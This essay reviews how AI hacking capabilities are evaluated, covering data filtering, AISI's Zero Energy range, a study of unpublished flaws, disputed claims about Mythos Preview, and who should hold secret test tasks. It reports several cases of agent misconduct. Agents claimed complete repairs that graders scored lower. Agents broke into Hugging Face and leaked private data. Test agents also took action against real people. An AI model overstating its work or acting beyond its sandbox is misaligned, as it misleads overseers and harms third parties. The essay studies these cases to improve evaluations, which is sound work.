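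It is less clear that filtering would work for hacking. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and were tested on what they knew, mostly through multiple-choice questions. Hacking depends more on skill, which a model can acquire by practising against a checker without reading anyone's solution. The relevant text is also harder to isolate. Bug reports, security patches and discussions of memory errors teach programmers to write safe software, and removing them all would probably make the model worse at programming. A filter that removed only finished exploits and benchmark solutions would do less damage, but the model could still learn much of the same material from other sources.

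Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using information it looks up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied with the question, as a search tool would do. None of the defences they tested withstood someone who both retrained the model and gave it the information. So even if every developer filtered out a published exploit, an agent with web access could still look it up.

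*Deep Ignorance* removed millions of documents on a whole subject, so it doesn't show how much a single benchmark release contributes. Researchers could measure that by training two copies of a small model, one with a benchmark's published solutions and one without, and testing both on new tasks that need the same techniques. The difference in their scores would measure the skill gained from the release, separately from any memory of its answers. The researchers would need far more than 40 test tasks, since the effect of one benchmark is likely to be small.

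## Whether closed tests can be trusted and who should hold them

Keeping tasks secret reduces contamination, but readers have to trust the testers who chose the tasks and wrote the scoring rules. How much trust this takes depends on what else the testers publish and what they stand to gain from the result.

### The Zero Energy range

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. Unlike an earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for models to find, so they have to discover their own. It also has stronger security controls.

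The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models worked without human help, with their cyber safeguards off.

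| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Counting it as a failure would lower the model's success rate to 92%, so leaving it out makes little difference. Readers can check this because AISI disclosed the interrupted run.

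Readers depend more on AISI to learn about errors in the test setup. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively started with a foothold in the network, though without login credentials. The result is good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they could break in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

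Nobody outside AISI could have found this error without access to the range. AISI disclosed it even though doing so made the result less striking, which is a reason to trust its other statements about the test. AISI may still have missed other errors.

### Whether secrecy makes a test last longer

A test becomes less useful when its tasks or answers leak to the models, and also when models improve enough to solve tasks they have never seen. Keeping the test secret slows the leaks but does not affect how quickly models improve.

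The Zero Energy range became outdated because models improved. The range was new, the models had no internet access, and there was no prepared solution to leak because the range had no planted route. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The next generation of models solved the range the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted by Constantin). By comparison, the public tasks in SandboxEscapeBench lasted about two months.

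Zero Energy can still distinguish between models by cost and speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical solution cost about 40% as much as GPT-6 Astra's. But the range can no longer show whether a better model would succeed more often.

The evidence from public tests is harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Leakage could explain part of the gap, because the older flaws had been public for longer. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Either way, replacing the tasks let the benchmark measure better models, which hiding the old tasks would not have done once a model had scored 100% on them.

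A private test can stay useful longer if it includes very hard tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the private FrontierCyber suite, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves 140 for later models. A public suite of equal difficulty would leave models the same room to improve until its solutions spread.

Secrecy is more useful for comparing models over time, because developers can't train on a range they don't have. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute. A newer version completed it in six of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no earlier model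 had passed, in three of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones.

Private tasks can also leak. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. A team that keeps its tasks off the web therefore has to contain the models it tests as well.

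*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* suggests tests that become harder as models improve, for example by having AI systems attack and defend against each other, so that a stronger attacker would face a stronger defender. But win rates against a changing opponent are difficult to compare from one year to the next.

### A study of flaws with no published solutions

The October 2026 study *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* shows what a closed test can add: the particular flaws it used had no public advisory or fix when the researchers ran the tests. Four of the five software environments contained flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, including some that they had reported privately and that nobody had yet patched. The fifth was a protocol variant they had built.

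Seven agent systems, each a model combined with the software that runs it, tried to attack and repair the same underlying flaws, with up to three hours per task. Automatic graders scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and a repair had to keep the program working. Attack scores were higher than repair scores in three environments and lower in two, and were 0.164 higher on average.

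For comparison, the researchers tested three systems on 209 publicly disclosed flaws. The system running GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, the one running Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 attacks and 120 repairs, and the one running GPT-5.3-Codex at 161 attacks and 175 repairs. An agent could have learned about many of these flaws from advisories or fixes, so the high success rates are weaker evidence of how it would do on a new flaw.

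The nonpublic flaws provide better evidence of that, because an agent had no published solution to copy. But we can't tell from the two sets of results how much publication helped, since they involve different systems and scoring rules, and the flaws may differ in difficulty. The researchers acknowledge this and add that a flaw with no public solution could still have been in a model's training data. To isolate the effect of publication, they could rerun the same systems on the same flaws without internet access, first without the published advisories and then with them.

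The tests also showed that agents overstated their work. Agents claimed a complete repair in 12 nonpublic cases with known scores, but nine of those repairs received less than full credit. Keeping the graders' tests private makes this finding more credible, because an agent that knew the tests could have written a patch just to pass them.

In 92 of 524 testing periods after a defender had blocked the original exploit, at least one other exploit still worked. Some of these periods involved unfinished repairs, so this isn't the failure rate of final patches.

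The researchers released anonymised results and the scripts that turn them into the published tables, so readers can check the arithmetic. They say they excluded 34 of the 288 task records because the runs hadn't completed properly, without regard to their scores, but readers can't inspect the runs to confirm this.

Readers also cannot check the graders. For one task, the researchers ran 41 checks against four versions of the program, including one they had deliberately broken. Seven of the checks passed the broken version, though a separate test rejected it. Outsiders found this kind of error in EVMbench, but here only the researchers and anyone they admit can look for more. They have offered controlled access and help with a full reproduction, subject to safeguards and the disclosure process.

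### Comparing one closed test with another

GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, but its average attack score in the October study was 0.133. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 0.593 and 0.519. OpenAI's safeguards may have blocked some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, or the software running it may have been poorly suited to these tasks. The model may also be worse at exploiting this kind of flaw. The withheld transcripts would help distinguish these explanations.

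The choice of tasks can matter even more. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, tested nine models on a planted flaw and on a real, previously unseen one in a large software library. All nine scored near the maximum on the planted flaw and zero on the real one, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. A company could make the same models look dangerous or harmless by reporting only one of these results.

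Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) also ranks models by how well they carry out attacks. A later addendum replaced some of the rankings after further tests. Booz Allen now argues that testing a model by itself understates the risk, and that evaluators should measure the whole system, including the model's tools and the software that directs it. This is sensible, but it makes different evaluators' results harder to compare, because each may build a different system around the same model.

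The closed tests produced different results on whether AI can exploit unpublished weaknesses. The Astra models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, Booz Allen's models all failed on the real flaw, and the systems in the October study averaged between 0.044 and 0.600 on attacks. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the models, targets and budgets differed. But an outsider can't tell which difference mattered most without running one evaluator's models on another's tasks.

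### What outsiders learned about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and restricted access to it because it considered the model too dangerous to release widely. For the same reason, it started Project Glasswing, a programme costing more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating the danger. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking benchmarks, and that its release had not caused a catastrophe.

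In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the research group Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence it could find. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the group judged the improvement in exploiting flaws to be real and large, putting Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5. But Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws in real software.

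Outsiders had several tests of exploitation to compare. Anthropic had first relied on private experiments. It reported that in one of them, the older Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. ExploitBench and ExploitGym then let outside researchers check the claim on tasks Anthropic had not chosen. The evidence still wasn't fully independent, because Anthropic worked with both research teams to measure its model.

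The main evidence that the model was better at finding flaws was a rise in CVEs from Project Glasswing, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. If a company spends 10 times as much and finds 10 times as many flaws, the model may be no better than the previous one. To check whether it was, outsiders would need to know how much each participant spent, or run an older model on the same software with the same budget.

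*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US policy institute IAPS, was less cautious, concluding that Anthropic's own assessments and independent evaluations pointed to significant advances in finding flaws as well as exploiting them. Both conclusions could be right, since a model may be much better at finding flaws even if the number of CVEs doesn't prove it. The distinction matters to a government deciding how urgently to act, because a model that mainly exploits known flaws makes fast patching more urgent, while one that finds many new flaws also threatens software that is fully up to date.

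Epoch AI's review suggests that outsiders can test a company's claim quite well if a good public benchmark covers the same skill. Without one, they depend on figures that the company and its partners chose to release.

### Partial remedies

Even publishing a random sample of tasks can leave serious faults hidden. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have faulty scoring and the team publishes 10 tasks at random. There is a 33% chance that none of the published tasks will have faulty scoring.

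Transcripts let approved reviewers check for cheating, as in the audits of Cybench. The reviewers also need a list of every run, because a developer could otherwise hand over transcripts of only its best runs.

Published configurations are easier to compare if evaluators report them in the same way. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces voluntary draft guidance, AI 800-2, that could help. CAISI released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, and is aimed at developers, companies that use AI and outside evaluators. But even with a complete account of the configuration, readers could not tell whether the secret tasks were any good.

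A team could also publish hashes of its private files before running the test. If it later shows the files to an auditor, the auditor can confirm that nobody has changed a scoring rule or replaced a task since the hashes were published. Publishing hashes takes almost no effort and gives attackers nothing useful, but it can't expose a task that was faulty from the start.

A second evaluator can find errors that the first one missed. The British and American institutes worked together on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included results from ExploitBench. Neither institute sells an AI model, and because ExploitBench is public, other groups could repeat that part of the assessment. But two evaluators that use the same tasks will both get wrong results if a task is faulty. If each uses its own secret tasks, they may not be able to explain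 why their scores differ. They would learn most by exchanging some tasks and running the same model on both sets.

### Who should hold the tasks

The researchers who build a benchmark usually understand it best, and they can correct it quickly. They also have a stake in their own paper's conclusions. The October study offers controlled access, but that offer will be useful only while someone is available to honour it.

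AI developers can afford to build hard tests and already have the models. But they may want a low score to avoid extra safeguards or a high one to help sell a security product, and this conflict of interest can distort results in either direction. Developers should keep testing their own models, since they need the results during training, but their private scores shouldn't be the only evidence for a decision to release a dangerous model.

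Specialist testing companies have less direct ties to the model, but many depend on AI developers for work. Irregular, for example, assessed GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. In its report, Booz Allen urges the United States to speed up AI-based cyber defence, the kind of work it could be paid to do. These interests don't make the results wrong. Clients could reduce the conflict of interest by agreeing in advance that the tester may publish unfavourable findings.

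Testing companies may also sell similar material to several customers. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios and quotes AISI thanking the company for building the ranges used in AISI's research. Nothing suggests that SpecterOps has given those ranges to anyone else, but an institute that hires such a company should make sure that a developer can't buy a close copy of its secret test to train on.

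Conferences and journals could check closed tests before publication. Anonymous reviewers of the October study, for example, can request access to its environments through the review process. Reviewers can demand corrections while the researchers still have a strong reason to make them. However, reviewers normally see a paper only once, and a conference has no staff to run the tests on next year's models. Some reviewers may also work for the companies whose models are in the paper. Conferences and journals are therefore better suited to checking closed tests than to holding them. They could require each paper to name the long-term holder and explain how other researchers can apply for access.

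A government institute can hold the tasks for years and use them to test models from competing companies. It can also consult security agencies, as AISI did for Zero Energy. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that governments should build their own testing capacity because commercial interests shape what companies share. The paper also warns that governments may decide not to publish their findings.

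A public body such as AISI can make serious mistakes. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Zero Energy can't yet be used to compare companies because AISI has reported results only for OpenAI's models, though it plans to test others.

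The classified American process is more secretive. Federal agencies had until 1 August to set it up, as Constantin noted in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026). Classification should protect the tasks from casual leaks and let testers use sensitive knowledge of real attacks. But it also prevents most independent researchers from checking the scoring, and they may not even learn how a model did. NIST's programme of tests on hidden data could be a more open alternative if the agency extends it to hacking, since the programme can keep the data secret without classifying the results.

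A government institute seems the best holder for tasks too dangerous to publish, if it reports its methods, failed runs and known mistakes, as AISI did with Zero Energy. An institute in another country should have the complete files and permission to publish its own conclusions. Each additional holder makes a leak somewhat more likely, but a single institute could repeat a scoring error for years without anyone noticing. Less dangerous tasks don't need this arrangement, and publishing them would help outside researchers find more of the mistakes in them.
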